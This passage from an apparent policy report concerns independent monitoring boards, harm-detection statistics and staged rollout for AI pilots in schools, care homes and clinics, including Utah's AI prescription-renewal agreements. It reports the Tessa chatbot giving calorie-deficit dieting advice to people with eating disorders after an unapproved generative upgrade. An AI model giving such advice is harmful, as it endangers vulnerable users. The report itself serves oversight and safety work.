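In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn against using a company's monitoring data as proof of safety. They give the example of self-driving cars in California, where companies had to report each time a test car's automated system disengaged. The companies drove on different roads, in different conditions, and recorded events differently, yet people were tempted to rank them by these reports.

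Incident counts for care chatbots can be misread in the same way. If one home reports 12 incidents and another reports three, the second may have a safer chatbot, or it may have fewer residents who use it, healthier residents, or night staff too busy to record incidents. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", written before anyone interprets the data, which states what is being measured, how much use it covers, where it applies, who records events and what the comparison is.

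Lin and colleagues also point out that the organisation with the best data is often the least independent. Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, could compare its crashes over 7.14 million miles with human driving because it had its own mileage records. Outsiders with only the public crash reports could not have made that comparison. Lin and colleagues would keep operators involved but require them to disclose their methods and, where possible, let others repeat the analysis.

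The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that such contracts prevent bad comparisons. The warning is also about comparing different systems, so a home can more reliably compare one chatbot's incident rate with its own earlier rate, provided staff record incidents the same way throughout.

### How Tessa changed after its trial

Tessa was a chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder. Its designers wrote its replies in advance, deliberately avoiding software that composes its own. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that seven reviewers monitored Tessa over six months by reading up to 52,129 user comments and the chatbot's replies, in a total of at most 60 hours.

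The team found that when a user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" They replaced automatic praise with more neutral replies. After many such changes, they reviewed another 26,305 lines of comments and found only minor errors.

The chatbot Tessa went through a randomised trial with 700 women, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health* reports, in its review of earlier chatbots, that the programme reduced users' concerns about weight and shape.

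In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which offered Tessa to the public, said nobody had told it about the change and that it would not have approved it. The founder of Cass said the change was part of the contract.

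In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people like her. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and recommended a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA withdrew the chatbot on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots. Gizmodo reported that outsiders could not tell how many of about 2,500 users had received similar advice.

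An earlier warning came in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorder charity sent screenshots of Tessa urging her to choose "healthy" snacks. Cass said this text was scripted rather than produced by generative AI, but a leader of the original research team denied that her team had written it. Cass also said that NEDA had reported a bad answer from the generative feature early in 2023, but NEDA's chief executive said she did not know which incident Cass meant. A version number on every reply and a shared log of complaints could have settled both disputes quickly.

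People wrote the replies Tessa used before its upgrade, so the designers could read everything it might say, which nobody could do afterward. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, since an algorithm judged the tone of users' messages. That is a fair point about the label, and it explains some of the clumsy replies in the early transcripts, but the algorithm helped select from replies that people had already written.

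A reviewer who asked the new version a few questions about losing weight would probably have found this fault in an afternoon, without a sequential test. The trial's good results applied to the earlier version, and no procedure required anyone to check whether they still held.

### What to do when the model changes

A sponsor has four main ways to handle a change of model, and it can combine them.

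| Response | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | The supplier changes nothing during the pilot | Known faults stay in place, and safety fixes arrive late |
| Retest | The new version must pass a fixed set of tests before users get it | The tests cover only the problems that someone thought of |
| Restart the count | The running score goes back to zero | Frequent updates can prevent the alarm from ever sounding |
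| Approve a range of changes in advance | Listed kinds of change need no new approval | Small changes can have large effects, and the supplier may stretch the list |

Freezing comes closest to a drug trial, where the pill stays the same throughout. It is the best choice for measuring whether a tool works. But if staff discover that a care chatbot gives wrong advice about medicines, a strict freeze keeps exposing residents to a fault the supplier could correct the same day. The freeze also has to cover the instructions, filters and reference documents around the model, because changing any of them can change the replies.

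Retesting would probably have caught Tessa's new feature. The tests should include invented conversations of several turns. The supplier should not see all of them beforehand, because it may tune the model to pass. The detector needs retesting as well as the chatbot. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes an experiment on a question-answering system that was meant to keep its miss rate below 10%. When the researchers replaced the model but kept settings based on the old model's scores, the miss rate rose to 16.4%. With settings based on fresh data from the new model, it was 9.9%.

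Restarting the score for each new version of the AI discards evidence from earlier versions. Suppose a supplier updates the care chatbot after every 100 users and each version harms 3% of them. If the score restarts each time, only about one version in four will set off the alarm. A supplier could avoid scrutiny without intending to.

E-values work better because the gambler can carry her money from one version of the AI to the next. If no version exceeds the acceptable rate of harm, every bet is still fair or unfavorable to her, so the false alarm rate stays within its limit. An alarm then indicates that at least one version was too harmful, but it doesn't identify which one. In simulations for *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, a count that continued through a change of model still detected 88% to 89% of later shifts.

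An old version's safe record can delay the alarm when a new version is harmful. After 300 users without an event, the gambler has less than a penny left, and even eight harmful events in a row would not bring her to the £20 that triggers the alarm. The sponsor should therefore start a fresh count when the model changes and keep the old one running. If the model changes only once, setting both alarms at £40 keeps the combined false alarm rate within 5%. Each further version adds another count, so a board that oversees a frequently updated tool must accept either more false alarms or slower detection of harm.

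The board can approve a list of minor changes in advance so that it doesn't have to meet about each one. The list should describe what users will experience, since technical names can hide how much is changing. For example, Cass called Tessa's generative feature part of a "systems upgrade". The list might allow new helpline numbers, stricter filters and corrections to existing text, but exclude free-form replies, a memory of earlier conversations and a new voice.

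For a pilot with vulnerable people, the best default is to freeze the AI version and allow only a short list of approved changes. An urgent safety fix should go live at once, and the sponsor should retest the tool within days and start a new count of harms from the first user of the changed version. If the fix makes something else worse, the sponsor can return to the old version or switch the tool off.

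Some changes will come without notice because many products rely on a model that another company runs. The sponsor can catch them by sending the system the same questions every morning and having someone compare the answers. Replies vary a little from day to day even without an update, but a large change is easy to spot, such as when a chatbot that has never discussed calories suddenly recommends a 500-calorie deficit.

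## Who should sit on the board, and what should it be able to stop?

When an alarm goes off, someone has to decide whether the tool stays on. In a clinical trial, the monitoring board advises and the sponsor decides. That works if the board's members are competent and independent, they can trust the figures they receive, and the sponsor listens. A school or care home that sets up its own board cannot assume that any of these conditions hold.

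### Members of a clinical board

The CTSA Collaborative DSMB Workgroup recommends at least three members, preferably an odd number so that votes are not tied. One member should know the disease and another should be a statistician. The chair should have served on a board before. If a question goes beyond the members' knowledge, they can invite an outside expert, who does not vote. A meeting usually lasts an hour or two, and members spend about as long preparing.

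The FDA's 2024 draft also asks sponsors to consider including someone with expertise in informatics and technology and, for trials with unusually high risks, an ethicist. In other ways it is vaguer than the 2006 guidance. *How to Run DMC?* (Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold, 2024) points out that the draft drops the earlier recommendations on the number of members and on including representatives of the patients concerned. The older advice suits schools and care homes better, because many pupils and residents never chose to take part in a pilot.

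Under the FDA's draft, members should have no other role in the trial and no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from payment for board work. People known to hold strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too. The CTSA manual extends the financial rule to members' immediate families. Under the manual, members should also declare conflicts at the start of every meeting and stay out of any discussion in which they have one.

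Guidance differs on whether board members can come from the sponsor's own institution. The CTSA manual accepts them if they have no financial or administrative conflict. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020) is stricter, recommending that a group with any member who is not independent of the sponsor use a name other than "data monitoring committee", such as "safety review committee".

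By that standard Woebot Health, which made the mental health app, had no monitoring board. Its founder, Alison Darcy, describes its safety committee in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*. Two company officers sat on it with a paid outside physician, who chaired it. Darcy reports that more than 1.5 million people used the app and that the company detected no serious adverse events. But serious adverse events count whatever their cause, including deaths unrelated to the app. If one user in 1,000 dies each year and everyone used the app for only two weeks, about 58 people would have died in that time. The committee evidently did not hear of most serious events among its users, so the absence of detected events is weak evidence that the app was safe.

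### Whom a school or care home should add

Doctors and statisticians alone would miss much of what can go wrong in a classroom or a residents' lounge, but a board of seven could include members who would notice it.

| Member | What this person might notice |
|---|---|
| Chair with experience of monitoring boards | The sponsor is asking for results it should not see |
| Statistician | An analysis treats 30 pupils in one class as 30 unrelated people |
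| Specialist in child development, disability or dementia | Pupils finish more exercises but have stopped asking classmates for help |
| Safeguarding specialist | The tutor replied kindly to a disclosure of abuse, but no adult received an alert |
| AI engineer or evaluator | Complaints began the day after the supplier changed the model |
| Two people who represent users | Residents are going to bed early to get away from the device |

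The AI specialist may be the hardest member to find, because the people who know a product best work for its supplier, and many other specialists work for its competitors. But this member only needs to know enough to read a log, ask what changed and recognise an evasive answer. The supplier's engineers can explain the details in the open session.

MYRIAD, a British trial of mindfulness teaching in schools, is a precedent for such oversight because it had an independent data monitoring and ethics committee. The researchers randomly assigned 85 schools, with more than 8,000 pupils aged 11 to 14, to teach ten mindfulness lessons or to continue their usual social and emotional teaching. Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022) reported that after a year the lessons had made no detectable difference to pupils' risk of depression, social and emotional functioning or well-being. They found no adverse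 events caused by the training.

Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues reported less reassuring results in a second analysis, *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence* (2022), which looked separately at pupils already at risk of mental health problems. Those in the mindfulness schools scored slightly worse on depression and well-being than similar pupils in the other schools, though the researchers considered the differences too small to matter clinically.

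A committee that looked only at adverse event counts or averages would have missed this effect. A board can detect it only if a questionnaire identifies pupils at risk before the pilot and every report gives their results separately. A specialist in children's mental health is the member most likely to ask for both in time to collect the data.

### Can a parent keep the results secret?

Members of a clinical board must keep the data and their discussions confidential. The CTSA manual warns that this may be hard for patient representatives, because sponsors often choose people who readily share what they know with advocacy groups. Such a member may want to "share the news" if results look important, so the manual recommends special training.

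A parent on the board whose own child is in the pilot would have a conflict of interest that training will not solve. Suppose the second review shows that pupils with an AI tutor are falling behind, but not by enough to cross the stopping boundary. She could take her daughter out, in which case other parents may guess why, or leave her with a tool she has reason to doubt. A doctor on the board with a child in the pilot would have the same conflict.

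It is better to choose parents whose children attend schools outside the pilot or have recently left. A care company could appoint relatives of former residents, or someone with early dementia who lives elsewhere. These members will know less about daily life with the tool, so a separate panel of current users and families should report problems to the board and help set the harm thresholds. The panel does not need to see interim results.

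The FDA's advice against members with strong views would exclude the parents who petitioned to cancel New York's high school pilots and any head teacher who has publicly championed the product. Both exclusions seem right, but a sponsor could abuse the rule to reject every worried parent. A fairer method is to show all candidates some invented results and ask when they would stop the pilot. Anyone who would always stop it or always continue it, regardless of the results, should not be on the board.

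Board members should keep trends in the results confidential, but a member who reads a conversation in which a child describes abuse must pass it on at once. Members should also be free to explain the charter in public. The CTSA manual suggests that even members' names may be confidential, but withholding them would defeat the purpose of having parents on the board.

### The VIGOR trial

In 1999 the drug company Merck began a trial called VIGOR, which compared its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older drug, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck hoped to show that Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems.

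By 1 November 1999, 79 patients taking Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 taking naproxen, according to Krumholz, Ross and colleagues (2007) in the BMJ article *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* The groups were almost equal in size, so the difference was roughly 3.5 standard errors, more than the three that a Haybittle-Peto boundary requires. Yale Alumni Magazine's *No early warning system* reports that Krumholz had testified in lawsuits over the drug, so he was not a detached observer.

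The board let the trial continue. Health Care Renewal's *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006) summarises an investigation by National Public Radio (NPR). The board told NPR in writing that it had been unable to tell whether Vioxx was harming patients' hearts, naproxen was protecting them, or both. The lack of a placebo group did make this hard to tell. But naproxen would have had to prevent nearly half of these events to account for the whole difference, and the trial specialist Curt Furberg told NPR that evidence of such protection was lacking.

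The cause also mattered less to the people in the trial than to future patients. Whichever explanation was right, those taking Vioxx were having more heart trouble than they would have had on naproxen, and the board had to weigh that against any benefit to their stomachs. A school board could face the same question if pupils with an AI tutor did worse than pupils with the old homework software, and it would not need to know whether the tutor was bad or the old software unusually good.

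At its last meeting, in December 1999, the board again decided against stopping, but asked Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait. When the chair, Michael Weinblatt, insisted, the company offered to analyse the events reported until a month before the study ended, and he agreed. As a result, Merck's journal article left out three of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients. The company withdrew the drug in 2004, as evidence of its risk to the heart grew.

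NPR also reported these ties between the board and Merck:

- Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair.
- Soon after agreeing to the cut-off date, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. Some patients were still taking the drugs.
- Another member, David Bjorkman, first said he had not spoken for Merck during the trial, then found that he had given talks for its speakers bureau in the summer of 1999.
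- A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes.

In the replies that Health Care Renewal quotes, Weinblatt and Merck's lawyer did not deny these facts but disputed what they meant. Weinblatt said that he had always used his independent medical judgement and that the board "had completed its task" before he took the contract. The lawyer said the employee's presence had not stifled discussion. Furberg thought the contract could be seen as a reward for loyalty, but nothing in the account shows that money changed a decision. The experts who told NPR that the trial should have stopped early were also speaking with hindsight.

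Merck announced in September 2006 that a 20-month investigation for a committee of its directors had found that senior management acted with integrity. In the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, a securities lawyer with no part in the litigation was not surprised, because lawyers hired by a company are "not paid to be impartial". The directors' main question was also whether managers had knowingly put people at risk, not whether the monitoring board was independent.

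An honest board could have made the same decisions, but this board's ties to Merck make it hard for outsiders to trust that it made them honestly. An AI pilot can easily avoid this problem. Members should accept no paid work from the supplier until at least a year after the last participant finishes. Employees of the sponsor and the supplier should leave before the closed session, and the board should choose the cut-off date for its own data. The FDA's draft also separates the jobs of two statisticians, which a small pilot might be tempted to merge. An independent statistician prepares and presents the closed report but is not a member, while another sits on the board and votes.

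### What goes into the charter

The sponsor or the board may draft the charter. The FDA wants every member to agree to it before the first interim analysis, and ideally before anyone enrols. A board that has seen results by group should not help redesign the trial.

| Subject | What the FDA's draft covers | What an AI pilot should add |
|---|---|---|
| Members | How the sponsor selects them, checks for conflicts, and adds or removes them | A ban on later work for the supplier |
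| Meetings | Schedule, quorum, who attends each part, and when to call an extra meeting | A member on call between meetings |
| Analyses | Planned interim analyses and safety checks | Separate results for named groups at risk and for each version of the AI |
| Confidentiality | Who prepares, sees and stores the results | An exception for anyone in danger |
| Powers | The recommendations the board can make | Who can switch the tool off, how fast and for how long |

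The draft also calls for a procedure for disbanding the board, including telling the FDA why. A school district usually has no such regulator, so it could quietly disband a board that had become inconvenient. The board's charter should require the district to publish its reasons.

### Advice, published advice or a power to suspend

Clinical boards give advice, and there is a good case for making this board advisory too. The sponsor knows what would replace the tool and which staff are available, and responsibility is clear if the sponsor makes the decision. Members may also speak more freely if their recommendation does not take effect automatically.

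In medicine, though, an ethics committee and a regulator can back up the board's advice. The European Medicines Agency expects a sponsor that rejects a recommendation to justify and document its decision. If the recommendation was to stop the trial or change it substantially, the agency strongly advises the sponsor to inform both bodies. Under the process the agency describes for disagreements, a board considering a recommendation to stop first consults outside experts, and recruitment may pause while it does. If the sponsor's representative disagrees, the board and the experts can meet senior managers who are independent of the trial. If that fails, the board may feel it has to go to the ethics committee or the regulator. In some EU countries, an ethics committee can stop a trial itself. When a district buys an AI tutor as ordinary practice, its board has no ethics committee or regulator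 to turn to, so the same advisory role would be much weaker.

Publication could replace some of that pressure. The sponsor would have, say, a week to either follow the board's advice or publish it with reasons for refusing. Officials whom voters or trustees can remove would still make the decision, and families would learn of the disagreement in time to act on it.

Publishing the board's advice reveals which way the results are heading, so families may leave the pilot and the comparison may never be finished. The European Medicines Agency warns that doctors who hear opposing views from the board and the sponsor are in an impossible position, and teachers would be too. Leaving out the figures helps only a little, since parents can guess why a board wants to stop. But when a board has advised stopping for harm and the sponsor has refused, informing pupils who cannot easily avoid the tool matters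 more than completing the study.

A binding power to suspend a pilot would be faster, and it would not depend on a sponsor that has reasons to continue, such as an announced delivery date. But a board can be wrong. With the looser harm boundary in the earlier school example, about one harmless tutor in eight would set off an alarm. The board is also unelected, and a sudden stop can hurt people, such as a resident who relies on a device to remind her to take her medicine.

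Giving VIGOR's board the right to insist that Merck stop the trial would have made no difference, because the board did not ask Merck to stop it. This stronger power is worth having only if the board's members are independent and see the right figures.

The best arrangement for vulnerable people is probably to let the monitoring board impose a short, binding suspension and publish its advice. The board could switch off the tool for up to 14 days if the results cross a harm threshold or a majority of members see a serious and immediate danger. The sponsor would then decide what to do, and would have to publish its reasons if it went against the board. People who depend on the tool would get a substitute or keep the functions they need under closer supervision. An elected school board may not be allowed to give outsiders final authority, so the time limit would also make this power easier for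 it to grant.

### Who is liable for a wrong stop?

If the board only advises, the sponsor decides whether to stop the pilot and is responsible if that decision is wrong. If the board can stop the pilot itself, a supplier might try to recover lost fees from the members, or a family might complain that a resident lost help she needed. The outcome would depend on local law and the contracts. Volunteers who fear a lawsuit may hesitate to stop a pilot, so the sponsor should insure them and cover claims over decisions made in good faith.

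The supplier's contract should treat a suspension as an ordinary event and fix any payment in advance. The sponsor runs the service, so it should remain responsible for providing residents or pupils with a substitute. It should also remain responsible for failing to stop the pilot. Otherwise, after an injury, it could argue in its defence that the board had not objected.

### Data, a switch and someone on call

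A board cannot use these powers if the supplier controls the data it sees. In VIGOR, the sponsor proposed the cut-off date that left out three heart attacks. An AI supplier could have even more control, because the conversations may exist only on its servers. The contract should require the supplier to send a copy of every log, with the AI's version number, to storage that the school or care provider controls. The independent statistician should work from that copy and from test results, incident reports and questionnaires that never pass through the supplier.

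The sponsor also needs its own way to turn the tool off. A web filter like the one in Los Angeles blocks the whole tool, but a board will more often want to stop one feature, one version or use at one school. Someone should test the shutdown process before the pilot starts, including on home devices if pupils use the tool there. Shutting down a chatbot while a distressed user is typing could harm them, so the process should show a message naming a person to contact and alert staff to any open conversation about danger.

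Between board meetings, how quickly the tool can be stopped depends on who may act alone. Any teacher or carer should be able to turn it off for one person immediately. A named manager could pause the whole pilot the same day and tell the chair, who would have 48 hours to gather a quorum, by phone if necessary. Similarly, the sponsor of a medical trial in Europe can already take an urgent safety measure first and submit the formal protocol change later.

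The board will also need to know why something went wrong. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose that hospitals review AI failures the way surgeons review deaths and complications, without looking for someone to blame. Staff would report an error or near miss and save what the user entered, the AI's reply, the version and any logs. A group of clinicians, informatics staff and safety specialists would then establish what set off the failure, how it arose, how it affected care and who should fix it.

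In one example, a doctor asks an AI assistant about a new patient's methotrexate, a drug that people with rheumatoid arthritis normally take once a week. Her records do not give the frequency, and her pill bottle is labeled for daily use. The AI recommends a daily refill, which could kill her. A count of harmful events would record one near miss. The review traces it to incomplete records and the AI's reliance on the label, and assigns five remedies, including an automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug and a pharmacist's review of risky refills.

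Mui and colleagues want the reviewers to be independent of the AI's developers and of the hospital's dealings with vendors. The reviewers would report to the hospital's safety committee, have authority to assign and track corrections, and follow a set threshold for alerting managers, vendors or regulators. If logs were missing or nobody knew which version was running, the reviewers would record that as a failing in itself. This is a good rule for pilots too, since a supplier would otherwise benefit from keeping poor records.

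The evidence for the method is thin. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications in five sample cases, but the errors were obvious and the clinicians' initials match those of two of the paper's authors. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the method prospectively. Such reviews also cannot show whether a tool does more harm than good, because they cover only failures that somebody noticed. They would work best as a supplement to the board, which could request a review after a serious event and receive the findings. In the United States, some of these reviews may qualify for legal confidentiality. Confidentiality helps staff speak openly, but the hospital should then give affected families a separate account of what happened.

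### When one monitor is enough

A full board would be excessive for a half-term trial of a grammar program in two classes. The CTSA Collaborative DSMB Workgroup sorts studies into four risk levels. It rates low-risk studies in vulnerable populations and studies that collect sensitive information as moderate risk. For a moderate-risk study at a single site, it accepts either a board or an independent reviewer. Many small AI pilots with children or care home residents would fall into this category.

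One monitor should be enough if the pilot is small and short, the tool does not hold open-ended conversations, and staff can switch it off without depriving anyone of help they need. The monitor needs the same independence, access to data and power to suspend the pilot as a board would have, and needs a deputy to cover holidays and illness. A safeguarding specialist or an experienced teacher from another district could do the job, with advice from a statistician if there are results to compare.

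A companion chatbot for residents with dementia needs a board even if only 20 people use it. A single monitor would have to judge distress, consent, the software's behaviour and the interests of people who may be unable to complain, and few people are qualified to judge all four.

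## When may a pilot expand, and when may a stopped one resume?

A board that can stop a pilot also needs a rule for letting it expand. In staged deployment, a sponsor introduces a system to successively larger or more exposed groups and decides between stages whether to proceed. Drug developers have long worked this way. They test a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then on a few dozen people to find a safe dose (phase I), on up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work (phase II), and on hundreds or thousands to compare it with the existing treatment (phase III). After approval, regulators watch for rare harms (phase IV).

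| Stage for an AI tool | Nearest drug stage | Question | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests without users | Laboratory and animal studies | Does it fail in ways that someone can foresee? | It handles invented cases that the supplier has not seen, and the off switch works |
| Silent running | None | Would it have been right about real people? | Reviewers who cannot tell which answers came from the AI rate them at least as safe as those of staff |
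| Supervised use by a few | Phases I and II | Can staff catch its mistakes in time? | No failure of the kind that should pause a pilot at once, and few corrections |
| Controlled comparison | Phase III | Are users better or worse off than similar people without it? | A benefit on the main outcome, with no harm boundary crossed |
| Wider use with surveillance | Phase IV | Do rare, late or new harms appear? | None, because monitoring continues for as long as people use the tool |

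In silent running, the tool receives real information but nobody acts on its output. A social work department could have an AI summarise 300 cases while social workers write their own summaries as usual, and then compare the two. No family suffers from a bad summary, though the tool still processes their private records. The method doesn't suit a companion chatbot, because what a resident says next depends on the chatbot's last reply.

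AI pilots are least comparable to drug trials on dose. Most drugs do more harm at higher doses, so researchers can start low and work up. New York limits the minutes that pupils spend on its pilot tools, but a pupil can get a disastrous answer in the first minute. A sponsor should instead gradually increase the number of users, how vulnerable they are, the features they can use and how much the tool does without a human check, changing one at a time. If a care company allows night-time use and opens the pilot to a dementia unit in the same week, and distress then rises, it won't know which change to undo.

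Pupils may also have a similar chatbot at home. If so, the school controls only what it adds, such as the teacher's instruction to use the tool, and some of the comparison group will be using AI too. Asking both groups about outside use before each review would at least show how much this weakens the comparison.

### Decisions that have to fit the school year

Schools cannot always move to the next stage as soon as the evidence is ready. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large, unnamed public education system. The researchers work at the Philippine education department's centre for AI research. One tool estimates young children's body measurements from photographs to help staff decide whom to refer. The team collected data at a first school and built an early model within two months. Adding other schools took more than six months longer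 because the team had to negotiate approval and access at several sites. The school calendar also limited when they could collect data and when officials could act on a decision. About a dozen schools have used the tool, and wider use depends partly on whether it can start with a new school year.

The second tool analyses children's reading aloud for signs that they may struggle to learn. Before wider use, internal reviewers asked for limits on who could see the risk scores, a comparison with existing screening, safeguards against stigmatising labels and a way to refer the children it flagged. Better software would not meet most of these conditions. If a tool correctly flags 200 children and the district has staff to see 40, expanding it mainly lengthens the waiting list. Legara and colleagues separate gaps that should block deployment from those that should limit it to a pilot or only need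 monitoring. They set no numerical cut-offs, and two cases cannot show that their checklist predicts which projects succeed.

A fixed calendar puts pressure on a district to expand a pilot before it has the evidence. Suppose a district must order licences in May for use in September, but the results of the supervised test arrive in July. It can expand without the results or wait a year, and the supplier will prefer that it expand. The charter should therefore set a last date for deciding to expand, and rule out expansion that year if the results are missing by then. A decision to stop should be able to take effect on any day of the term.

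### Starting sites in random order

A sponsor that hopes to reach every site can learn from the rollout by using a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of sites start one after another in random order. For example, a care company that wants to put a companion device into 40 homes with 30 residents each could divide the homes into four groups of ten and add one group every two months.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
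|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Without | With | With | With | With |
| Group B | Without | Without | With | With | With |
| Group C | Without | Without | Without | With | With |
| Group D | Without | Without | Without | Without | With |

After period 2, the monitoring board can compare 300 residents who have the device with 900 who do not. If 10% of residents normally go into hospital in two months and the device raises this to 15%, the expected difference is about 1.9 standard errors. This assumes that residents of the same home are slightly similar, with an intraclass correlation of 0.02. A difference of that size would cross the looser harm boundary of 1.645 from the school example, so the board could hold back the other three groups and their 900 residents would never be exposed.

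The plan needs a gap of a few weeks between steps so that the board can review group A's results before group B starts. The contract must let the company cancel the rollout to later homes.

The analysis also has to account for changes over time, because most use of the device falls in the later periods. Suppose the device has no effect, but winter flu raises hospital admissions from 10% in the first three periods to 14% in the last two. The pooled rate for the whole study would be 12.8% with the device and 10.4% without it. Comparing homes within the same period removes this false difference.

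By period 5 every home has the device, so no comparison group is left to reveal late harm. When the benefit is still in doubt, an ordinary trial in which half the homes go without the device for a year gives a clearer answer. The stepped wedge is more useful after a tool has passed such a trial, when the company can't equip every home at once.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has written stages into its contracts with AI companies. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside state rules for a limited time while a company tests a product. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The AI then approves the renewal or refers her to a doctor. Doctronic's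 health chatbot had already handled more than 14 million chats, and the pilot added the power to renew prescriptions.

Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The signed text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), required a check on only the first 250 patients in total, across drugs ranging from eye drops to blood thinners. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the rule has since changed to 250 prescriptions in each medication group, and the office must approve each group's move to the next phase. This is an improvement, since 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets provide little evidence about blood thinners. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will check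 at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

The office has also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which the arrhythmia trial dropped in 1989 after deaths rose among patients taking it. The list also included donepezil and memantine, which treat dementia, so some people answering the AI's questions may have failing memories.

Later agreements set clearer conditions for expansion. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set minimum rates of agreement between doctors and Legion Health's AI, which renews psychiatric medicines. Nolla Health's AI may issue first prescriptions for mild acne. Its pilot was one of three that Utah added in autumn 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

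| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Review afterwards | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | No number in the agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then monthly samples | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | All, by two doctors | Weekly reviews, then at least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stop" |

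A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, in which the AI must not prescribe. Counting hard stops separately makes sense because every disagreement lowers an agreement rate equally, whether the AI was too cautious or made a mistake that could have poisoned someone. The numbers are also too small to rule out rare dangers. By the rule of three, if 250 renewals include no dangerous mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about one in 80.

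Whether a pilot passes an agreement threshold can depend on how agreement is defined, as Doctronic's own results show. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. The higher figure is biased towards the AI, because a second doctor reviewed the objections but apparently not the approvals. Doctronic would pass Nolla's 95% gate only if the 97% figure were used.

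Doctors disagree with each other, so perfect agreement between doctors and the AI is also the wrong standard. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with one another. Under its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office now expects companies to publish that comparison every quarter, along with the date of each phase change and the results that justified it. A sponsor should choose one measure before the first case and have the second doctor also review a random sample of approvals.

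Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in the first phase, with doctors approving every renewal. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. If those are the prescriptions that count towards the gates, at most two medication groups can have reached 250. The original agreement ran until October 2026, and the office had to make a new decision for the pilot to continue. In November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available.

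### Was Utah right not to suspend the pilot?

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which helps regulate the state's doctors, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the pilot only after it launched. It argued that each refill is a chance for a doctor to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works. The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) says that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that the board's role was advisory.

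The state had the better argument about April, because the board cited no injury or bad result and patients still had a doctor's check. But that argument does not settle what should happen when the check ends. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, so the decision rests with the state. The licensing board has since formed a working group that meets regularly with the office. That group would be a natural choice to review the evidence before each change of phase.

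Officials had reason for both confidence and caution. About three months into the pilot, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious safety incidents and rated the known disagreements as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses when someone deliberately tried to mislead the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. In May the office examined whether to require access to patients' health records, the subject of its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The slides for the medical board list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

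The larger gap is that Utah's phases change how closely doctors check the AI but include no controlled comparison. The planned measures are approval, agreement, escalation, speed and satisfaction. Doctronic could pass every phase without anyone learning whether its patients are hospitalized more or less often than people who renew prescriptions through a clinic. The state's slides do list a "clinical trial framework" as one option for future regulation.

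### The chatbot for Utah's pupils

Utah signed its first agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, whose mental wellness app schools can offer to teenagers (TechBuzz News, 2024). Before the signing, Zach Boyd, director of Utah's AI office, expected the company to start with a small group of pupils and expand as it met safety standards, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare*.

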